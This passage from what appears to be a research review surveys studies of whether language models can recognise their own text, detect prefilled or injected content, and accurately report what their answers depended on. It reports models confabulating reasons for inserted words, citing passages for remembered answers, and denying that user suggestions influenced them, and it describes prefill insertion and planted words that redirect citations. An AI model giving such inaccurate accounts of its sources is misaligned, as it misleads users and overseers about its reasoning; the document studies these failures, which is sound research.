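| A developer prefilled "five" | No | No | No, if the model trusts the page |
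| A developer prefilled "six" | No | Yes, if the model was about to say six | Yes |
| The model gave "five" a 2% chance, and the random draw picked it | Yes | No | No |
| The model misread the page, said five, then read it again | Yes | Yes | Not any more |

A belief record lists who generated a claim under its source and who endorses it under its holder. The record has no entry for intention, but intention may be the best clue a model has to whether it generated something.

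### Certainty on its own text

At each step, a model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_v$. The *entropy* of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

measures how undecided the model is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a 99% favourite with one rival gives 0.06.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model processes its own text than when it processes other text. Some of their comparisons involve more than a difference in authorship. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, which are a very different kind of text.

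A fairer test used five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This can't be because one model writes more predictably than the rest, since the others would then also have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The gap was smaller in this test and grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

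The effect comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage:

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Also in the user's turn and without chat formatting |
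| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | In all three settings, by a wider margin |

It is odd that the middle two stages are enough, because they don't require the model to practise on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that these stages make the model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

### The surprise signal

That suggestion depends on how a model reacts to the token it has just received. If the model gave that token probability $p(w)$ one step earlier, the token's *surprise* is $S = -\log p(w)$. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, because both are the average of $-\log p$ under those probabilities. The two may not be equal for another writer's text, so a model could in principle detect words it didn't write without using any information about style.

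G. and Lindsey added single tokens, some likely and some unlikely, to fixed contexts and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. The change was roughly

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

A token more surprising than expected raised the entropy, and a less surprising one lowered it. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base and chat models. But $\beta$ was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering activations towards the model's representation of high surprise also raised the entropy, so surprise is one cause of the effect. The experiments did not establish how the effect works or what else contributes to it.

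Low surprise alone is a poor test of authorship, since the Declaration of Independence is unsurprising to any model that has memorised it. A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), found that Llama had very low entropy on famous texts but almost never claimed to have written them.

High surprise doesn't reliably lead to a correct report either. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced "the" with an odd word, such as "scarf", each time a model wrote it. Surprise over the following tokens rose in all 19 open-weight models, as it would after any nonsense. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been changed. Some models treated the inserted word as their own. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and others apologised for a slip. Still others blamed a typo in the user's question.

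### Whether the model meant to say it

A model that draws its words at random may have no definite intention that it could look up. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to "secretly choose" one of ten options. Every run had the same transcript up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained its own choice. The later answers were spread across the ten options. When the experimenters wrote a secret choice into the context, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Without one, the model's explanations followed whichever option it had happened to name.

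Some prompts produce something closer to a plan. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The chat version kept naming the same few foods, while the base version named a wider range. G. and Lindsey then prefilled the chat version's answer with "Haggis is", which it had written in reply to "Describe haggis". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed the haggis prompt, and this held for all eight subjects they tried. Although the model had generated those words, they did not fit what it was about to write in answer to the food prompt.

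Llama could also report such prefills. In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. G. and Lindsey then patched the key-value cache at the user's tokens, replacing the entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. In each of the eight subjects, at least one timing of a patch designed to create a mismatch made Llama report answers it had written freely as prefilled.

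The patches worked even when the answer was already complete and Llama was about to give its verdict, so Llama seems to make the comparison when asked rather than marking the answer as foreign earlier. The comparison does not depend on the surprise signal. Keeping only the part of the patch's effect along the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, while keeping only the rest reproduced the full effect.

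G. and Lindsey interpret the cached entries as a stored intention, but the patch replaces the question as well as any plan. Once the cache represents a request to describe haggis, the model could accept an answer about haggis by working out afresh what it would have said, without using a stored intention.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled their answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added the activation pattern for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word, and asked the same question. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of bread.

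Adding the pattern after the prefilled word had no similar effect. Lindsey also injected the concept of an unrelated word, to test whether any disturbance would produce the same result. The transcript was identical in every condition, so Claude's judgement about whether it had chosen the word depended on activations from before the word appeared. Claude was wrong when it claimed the word, because it had not chosen it.

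Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, question how much such reports reveal. They studied a related test by Lindsey, in which a model must say whether a researcher has injected a "thought" and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 did both in about 20% of Lindsey's trials at the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald ran the test on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer. It named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

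Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, and then guess. At many layers even the detection was doubtful, because Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a better result. A model detected injections into its key-value cache in 39.9% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, provided the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist in the cache without the model recognising them as its own thought.

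Their objection applies to the "bread" experiment only by analogy, since they did not run that experiment. An alarm that ignored content could not explain why Claude accepts a word when the matching concept is present. But Claude could accept the word without finding an intention to write it. It may have estimated how likely "bread" was given everything before it, and the injection would have raised that estimate.

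### Disowning a claim and still agreeing with it

A model that recognises a prefill does not necessarily reject its content. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the other option. They measured whether the model, when asked, recognised that the text was not its own, and whether it reverted to its usual preference.

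Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% when the insertion was a passage of visible reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on inserted and genuine text, so guessing gives 50%. Opus never classed genuine text as inserted, so it detected about 35% of the insertions. With the most explicit prompting it detected 95%, so the lower figure partly reflects how the question was asked.

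Across models and conditions, the rates of recognition and reversion were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$). For Opus 4.5, the two came apart in about a third of trials or more:

| What the researchers inserted | Disowned the text but followed it | Claimed the text but reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| The start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| A whole earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Disowning the inserted reasoning and reverting to the original choice depended on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the reasoning, Anthropic's models disowned it more often but reverted about as often as before. Reversion depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. A model may therefore go back to indie games because the text conflicts with its usual preference, regardless of who wrote it.

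A model can also be more likely to endorse an answer if it believes it wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when it could see it. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model. The answering model then switched to a different answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier one visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

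Some models also seem to infer authorship from quality. Wang and colleagues report that, on software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini claimed successful attempts as their own more readily than failed ones. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and its verdicts changed when the researchers removed the tags.

### Judging a text on its own

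Models are much worse at recognising their own writing without the conversation around it. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write short texts and then guess which of the ten had written each one. Their guesses were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On the longer texts, only four models ever named themselves. The GPT and Claude families received 97.7% of the guesses, though they had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning associated good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 did not exist yet.

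Other studies have found that models recognise their own text well. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to the design of the tests. Models generally did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one. They also did better when the texts were in the user's message than when they were in the assistant's turn, where the format presents every candidate as the model's own.

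The main confound was again quality. Models claimed the text they judged better as their own, so they did well against weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. Quality does not explain everything, because when St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally strong opponent for pairs in the user's message, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations.

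Losing the original prompt also removes a useful clue. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise) to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries from human ones. With the prompt included, perplexity separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.2%. Without it, the AUROC was 47.9%, no better than chance, though a linear probe on the activations still reached 99.2%.

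The activations therefore contain evidence that a human didn't write the text, even without the prompt, though the model may not use it. Telling a machine's summary from a journalist's is also easier than telling Llama's from Qwen's, and the harder task is closer to what Bai and colleagues asked for.

### One model, several authors

The question "Did you write this?" is also ambiguous when one model has written in several voices. Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 personas. Llama then judged whether it had written the summaries, both as each persona and as its default Assistant. The Assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's, though the same weights had produced both. The Assistant also gave the base model's summaries about as high a probability as its own, as if the question were whether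 it could have written them.

The judgments were not symmetrical. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with 0.30. For personas far from the Assistant, the best predictor of whether persona $e$ would claim a text was

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}) - H_e(\text{text}),$$

that is, how much lower the persona's entropy on the text was than the Assistant's. G. tried 22 other personas as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant ranked among the three best references. Asvin G. suggests that the model weighs two possible authors, the current persona and the default Assistant, though this evidence is correlational.

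Steering experiments give some causal evidence that entropy plays a role. Pushing activations in the low-entropy direction made Llama label almost every summary as its own, including those written by humans, and pushing them the other way made it label almost none as its own. Most of this effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens never made Llama label human text as its own. Its answer therefore depends heavily on the model's state before it reads the text.

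### What the model could have recorded

A transformer keeps no record that it generated a token. A sampled token returns to the model as input in the same way as a prefilled one. If a developer prefills "six" where the model would have written "six", the key-value cache is the same as if the model had written it, so no later step can depend on which of them did. A model can infer authorship only from how well the words fit what it would have written. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, calls self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution".

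Intention is different, because the cache does preserve activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey's experiment shows that Claude's judgement can depend on them, so the attribution is based partly on stored information. These activations are closer to a forecast than to a record of what the model did, and the model still has to compare that forecast with the text. Most experiments on this mechanism used short prompts and either Llama-3.1-70B or Claude models from 2025. The comparison may work differently in longer tasks, where a model's own words alternate with tool outputs and files.

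The transcript is a more dependable record when models use it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected when their original choice and reasons were in the context. Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often when the first turn contained only the letter of their chosen answer, even though they could still read that letter. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models objected almost every time in both versions.

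Wu also ran a version with 50 people. The page where they justified their choices sometimes showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

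## Reliance: whether a model can say what its answer depended on

A model may correctly identify an answer as its own and still be wrong about where the content came from. If the assistant cites the museum's page for a closing time that came from its training, the page *supports* the answer, but the answer did not *depend* on the page. When the user asks where the answer came from, the assistant gives a *source report*, which is accurate only if it identifies what the answer depended on.

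| What happened | Does the page support the answer? | Did the answer depend on the page? | Accurate source report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant read six on the page and had no other way to know | Yes | Yes | "From the page" |
| It remembered six from training and cited the page | Yes | No | "I already knew" |
| It mistook the page's last-entry time, five, for the closing time | No | Yes | "From the page" |

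A correct citation shows only that the page supports the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026), which describes a system for tracing evidence in generated answers, therefore scores citations separately from the effect of removing a document.

### Citations for remembered answers

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured dependence by changing the evidence. They gave a model a question with retrieved passages, then picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both its answer and the passages. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it was following the passages, and if it repeated the original, it was answering from memory.

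In six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages.

The rate rises as the false date becomes less plausible. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that took the original date from the passage could still reject an absurd replacement, so some of the claims counted as remembered may have depended on the passages when the model first answered.

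The usual way to check a citation is to have a second model judge whether the passage implies the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this could not separate remembered claims from the rest. This method cannot work in ordinary use, because the museum's page lists six whether or not the assistant needed it. Their result also reflects errors by the checker, which read edited passages that did not contain the remembered date and failed to detect the mismatch.

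Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages worked better, averaging an AUROC of 0.79. But it mostly detects whether a model can produce the value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the values, and it still followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

A small change to a retrieved passage can also change which passage a model cites without changing its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the original passage was still there.

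Four planted words moved the citation for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, for 9% of claims on a third, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Even three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The planted words state part of the claim, so the new citation has some basis, but a reader who followed it would find only a broken sentence at the end of an unrelated plot.

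### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce citations. They had the model complete sentences such as "The capital of Uganda is", after a document that either gave the capital or stated a fact about something else. After "Kampala", the model would either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The difference $D$ between its scores for these two tokens measures its inclination to cite. They copied activations between the two runs and calculated

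$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}},$$

which is 0 if a patch leaves the irrelevant run unchanged and 1 if it fully restores the inclination to cite.

The process starts by matching names. The first layer adds information at "Uganda" in the document, which the model later carries to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question has the same words in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently must hold at once before the model cites.

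The activations at the answer token were not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite, though we would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it took its answer from that document. Van Dort and Heuss also recovered more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components involved by 20%, with almost no effect on the answers. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, rather than as a result of it.

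The experiment does not show that matching names is enough, because every relevant document both named Uganda and gave its capital, while the irrelevant ones did neither. Including a document that named Uganda without giving its capital would test whether the name alone is enough. The result comes from one small model, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how that model produced the answers themselves.

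### A source trace in the cache

If a user asks where an answer came from, the model might reread the document it was given, compare the answer with its knowledge from training, or use something it stored while answering. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They started with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols, and wrote one-sentence documents for each. They tested four open-weight OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with their knowledge from training, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge.

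For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected behaviour was:

| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, which were 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions. The percentages below therefore describe only these runs.

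The researchers let the model answer, edited its key-value cache, and then asked it about the source. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so cache entries from one run fitted exactly into another.

| Edit made after the answer | Models tested | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the document, keep the question and answer | All four | 0% |
| Keep the document, replace the question and answer entries with those from a run that reported the other source | All four | 100% |
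| Steer the question and answer entries towards the other source | The two smaller ones | 98.9% to 100% |

The zero in the first row is evidence against the idea that the model rereads the document to work out where its answer came from. After the model answered "Tokyo" from a document about France, the document was edited to say that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. The model could quote the new text when asked, but it still reported that its answer came from the document. Likewise, after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that said "Paris" never changed its report.

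For the transplants in the second row, Afendulev and colleagues used pairs of runs with identical questions and answers. The document in the first run said that Paris is the capital of France, and the one in the second was about snow. When they copied the first run's question and answer entries into the second, the model attributed "Paris" to its document, which still only mentioned snow. The answer's words did not change, so the model cannot have decided by comparing them with its knowledge. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted entries.

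For steering, Afendulev and colleagues used the difference between the average value vectors in runs with supporting documents and in runs with irrelevant ones, computed at each layer and separately for the question and the answer. They fitted these directions on some kinds of fact and tested them on others. The table gives results for shifts of three times that difference. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed at most 1.1% of reports. The fitted directions account for nearly all of the transplant's effect. When they transplanted the entries but kept the components along the fitted directions (for keys as well as values) at their original level, only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's changed. When they transplanted only those components, 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's changed.

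The model's report therefore depends on a trace from the time it answered, which makes it a kind of recorded attribution. The trace could record that the model took the answer from the document, or only that a document giving the answer was present. The directions came from comparing runs with and without such a document, so they cannot show which of the two the trace records.

In the first row of the table of documents, the models answered "Paris" after reading about France. They also answered "Paris" after reading about snow, so removing the document about France would probably not have changed the answer. The experiment still treats "document" as the normal report for that case, so a model can score perfectly for following the trace while misreporting what its answer depended on.

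In three of the four models, replacing only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while replacing only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. Most of the trace therefore exists before the model writes the answer, as it would if it recorded that a document was available. However, the question's entries include the last tokens before the answer, where the model is already choosing the answer's first word, so it could have chosen a source by then.

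Some evidence suggests that the trace is connected with use. Afendulev and colleagues steered the models along the same directions while they were answering, against their instructions. When a model had been told to trust a document that said "Tokyo", steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to "Paris". When the models had been told to prefer their own knowledge, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. However, steering a signal that a relevant document is present might have much the same effect, because a model that detects no relevant document can draw only on its memory.

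### Defining influence by removal

To judge whether a source report is accurate, researchers need an independent measure of what the answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, obtained one by removing the information and asking again. Suppose a piece of information $s$ points to the answer $a_s$, and the model answers $a$ when it sees $s$. They ran the question four more times without $s$ and counted the number $c$ of those runs that still gave $a_s$. Then

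$$\text{influence}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3, \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds allow for randomness in a model's answers. If the model adopts a suggestion and gives the same answer in exactly two of the four reruns, the case is too close to classify.

They asked each model to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge. In both of the following cases, that line was wrong:

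| | *Dallas* | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which character did Patrick Duffy play? | How many houses are in a game? |
| User's suggestion | J.R. Ewing (wrong) | 32 (right) |
| Model's answer | J.R. Ewing | 32 |
| Four answers without the suggestion | Bobby Ewing every time | 32 every time |
| $c$ | 0 | 4 |
| Did the suggestion influence the answer? | Yes | No |
| What the model credited | None | The user's suggestion |

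Zhou and colleagues scored the reports by balanced accuracy across influential and non-influential information, so a model that always or never credits the user scores 0.50. On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most rarely reported that a suggestion had influenced them when it had. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol credited 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of those that had made no difference.

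### Training on what removal shows

Zhou and colleagues then used the reruns to create training data, in a method they call CREDIT. The model answers a question with some added information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The reruns show whether that information influenced the answer. A program rewrites only the model's final line to match, naming the source or writing "none", so no human has to label the data. The model then trains on the corrected response.

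Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose in all four models they trained:

| Model | Before | After | After, on answers that agreed with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The last column is the better test because it includes only answers that match the user's suggestion. A rule that credited the user for every matching answer would also do well overall, since models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them, but it would score exactly 0.50 in this column.

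Training the reasoning did not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final line. Its training examples often ended with "none", which might have taught it to deny the influence, but the scores were nearly the same, at 0.73 and 0.50, when they excluded the final line from training. A user who sees only the answer would miss the acknowledgment.

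CREDIT's gains partly carried over to kinds of information it had not covered, such as a tag in the question's metadata, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions learned to credit either the user or nobody, and its score for reporting reliance on tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

The improved reports may not come from the model examining how it reached an answer. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion partly predicted which answers the suggestion had influenced, with an AUROC of 0.78. Including the model's own statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement adds some information. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are more accurate, not that they are introspective.

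Their definition also shares a weakness with the detector that Abbas and colleagues tested. When an answer agrees with the suggestion, the removal test checks only whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. In one case the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and explicitly relied on a search result in its reasoning. The result still counted as non-influential because three of the four reruns gave the same answer without the search.

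### When either source would do

A larger problem with the removal test is that it misses both sources when either alone is enough, a problem Doyle also found in Gärdenfors's definition of a reason. Suppose the assistant has no memory of the closing time, but both the page and the transcript of the phone call give six. Removing either one leaves the answer the same in all four reruns, so both count as non-influential. The correct final line would then be "none", even though "none" is supposed to mean that the assistant answered from its own knowledge. De Kleer's label for the answer is $\{\{\text{page}\}, \{\text{call}\}\}$, which names both sources and shows that either is enough.

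Zhou and colleagues' experiments avoid this case, because whenever they supplied several pieces of information, the pieces supported different answers. Real documents often repeat themselves. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long reports, in which a sentence may restate a figure from a chart. They took questions that a model answered correctly and masked the place that annotators had marked as the evidence. Then they masked every place that stated the fact:

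| Model | Still correct with the marked place masked | Still correct with every place masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop is large in all four rows. Removing one place at a time would have missed the dependence in 41% to 56% of these answers.

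Some attribution methods remove passages in many random combinations and estimate each one's contribution. Yuan and colleagues found that when the context contained copies of a passage, one such method, ContextCite, divided the credit among them, so the marked passage received about a third of what it would have received alone. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead proposes crediting a passage only with what the model could not recover from the rest of the context. If a page and a call both gave six as the closing time, neither would receive any credit for it under that rule.

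Database researchers have a definition that handles this case. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, call a row a *counterfactual cause* of a result if deleting it makes the result disappear. A row is an *actual cause* if it becomes a counterfactual cause after the deletion of some set $\Gamma$ of other rows, where deleting $\Gamma$ alone leaves the result in place. Its *responsibility* is

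$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \min |\Gamma|}.$$

For the closing time, deleting the call makes the page decisive, so the page is an actual cause with $\Gamma = \{\text{call}\}$ and a responsibility of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The call also has a responsibility of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because deleting the page makes the call decisive. In the query about the 5:30 bus, the bus row has a responsibility of 1, because removing it eliminates the result regardless of what else is present.

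If a query has no exceptions and any row may be deleted, the actual causes are exactly the rows that appear in de Kleer's label. If we delete every row outside one of the label's minimal sets, the result still holds. Deleting any row in that set as well removes the result, because a minimal set contains only rows that the result needs once the others are gone. The label contains more information than the responsibilities, since it shows which rows can replace each other and which are needed together.

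A similar criterion for language models would have to test combinations of sources. With four reruns for each combination, ten sources would take $4 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 4{,}092$ reruns. If each source states the whole answer, an experimenter can instead remove all ten and then restore each one alone, which takes $4 \times 11 = 44$ reruns. In the museum example, the assistant would fail with both sources removed and succeed with either one restored, which recovers the label. Answers that need several facts together, such as whether the 5:30 bus leaves time for a visit, would still require testing combinations.

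Someone also has to find the sources that state the same fact. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for these copies and verify them. Masking the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between masking only the marked place and masking every annotated place.

The model's own memory is harder to include because nobody can delete it for a rerun. Meliou and colleagues allow some rows to be fixed, and a row is not a cause if a fixed row can always take its place. If the assistant already knows a famous museum's hours, its memory acts like a fixed row, and the page and the call both have a responsibility of zero. A fair report would then name memory as a third sufficient source. It should not say that the assistant did not use the page, because the test does not establish that.

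Removing sources also cannot show which of two the model used when either would have been enough. Yuan and colleagues make this point about copies of a fact, and it also applies to the page and the call. The question does not arise for a database, because its provenance lists every derivation, but a model may have taken "six" from only one of the two texts.

Experiments on the cache might help. Afendulev and colleagues offered their models only "document" or "knowledge" as a source, but a researcher could instead ask a model to choose between the page and the call. Kumar and Chopra found separate source and user directions, which suggests that some models could represent that difference. The researcher would tell the model to take the hours from the page in one run and from the call in another, then exchange the cached entries for the question and answer between the two runs. Afendulev and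 colleagues tried something similar with one document and two instructions, but their models gave different answers, which could have affected the trace. Here the answer would be "six" both times. The cache might still carry the instruction, so the researcher would have to check any change in the report against runs in which the model had the same instruction but did not follow it.

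## Whether models keep the sources of what they learned in training

An assistant that answered "six o'clock" from memory can truthfully tell the user "I already knew", but the user may then ask where it learned that. The training data could have included the museum's own site, a travel guide and an old forum post, which deserve different amounts of trust.

Ordinary training has no step that would save the answer. For each document $d_t$, it measures how badly the model predicts the text, as a loss $L$, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that loss:

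$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(d_t;\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights before the document and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages over many documents. Every document changes the same weights, and each change depends on the ones before it. Even with a log of every step, subtracting the travel guide's share would not undo its effect, because the later steps would have been different without it. If fifty pages gave the museum's hours, none of them is the single origin of the fact. A database that tracks provenance would store the fifty pages as variables joined by plus signs, but the weights hold only the combined effect of all the updates.

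### Finding the document from outside

Someone with access to the training data can look for a source without asking the model. One method searches the data for documents that support the answer. Another estimates each document's *influence*, which is how much less likely the answer $a$ would be if the model had trained without document $d$:

$$I(d) = \log p_{\theta}(a) - \log p_{\theta_{-d}}(a).$$

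Retraining the model once per document would take far too much compute, so researchers approximate the second term, often from gradients. Even an exact figure would share the removal test's weakness with redundant sources, because it would be close to zero for each of the fifty pages.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested the search method on questions for which they knew the right document. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They then continued training nine open-weight models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and asked questions that the articles answered. A search method succeeded if it ranked the supporting article, or a rewritten version of it, in its top ten. The articles came with decoys that had the same topic and much of the same wording but lacked the facts that supported the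 answer.

Li and colleagues compared existing text-search methods with a ranker they had trained on other articles, using features of both the text and the model's activations. The table shows how often each found a supporting article:

| How they put the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
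| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but does not prove that the document caused it. In this experiment, a document that supported the answer had usually also caused it, because the models had nowhere else to learn the invented facts. But a document listing a museum's opening hours could easily support a model's answer without having caused it, because the model could have learned the hours elsewhere.

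### Teaching a model to name the document

Users rarely have the training data, so it would help if the model could cite its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", built from the surnames in it. They used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to add an identifier to its answer, then tested it on the other half.

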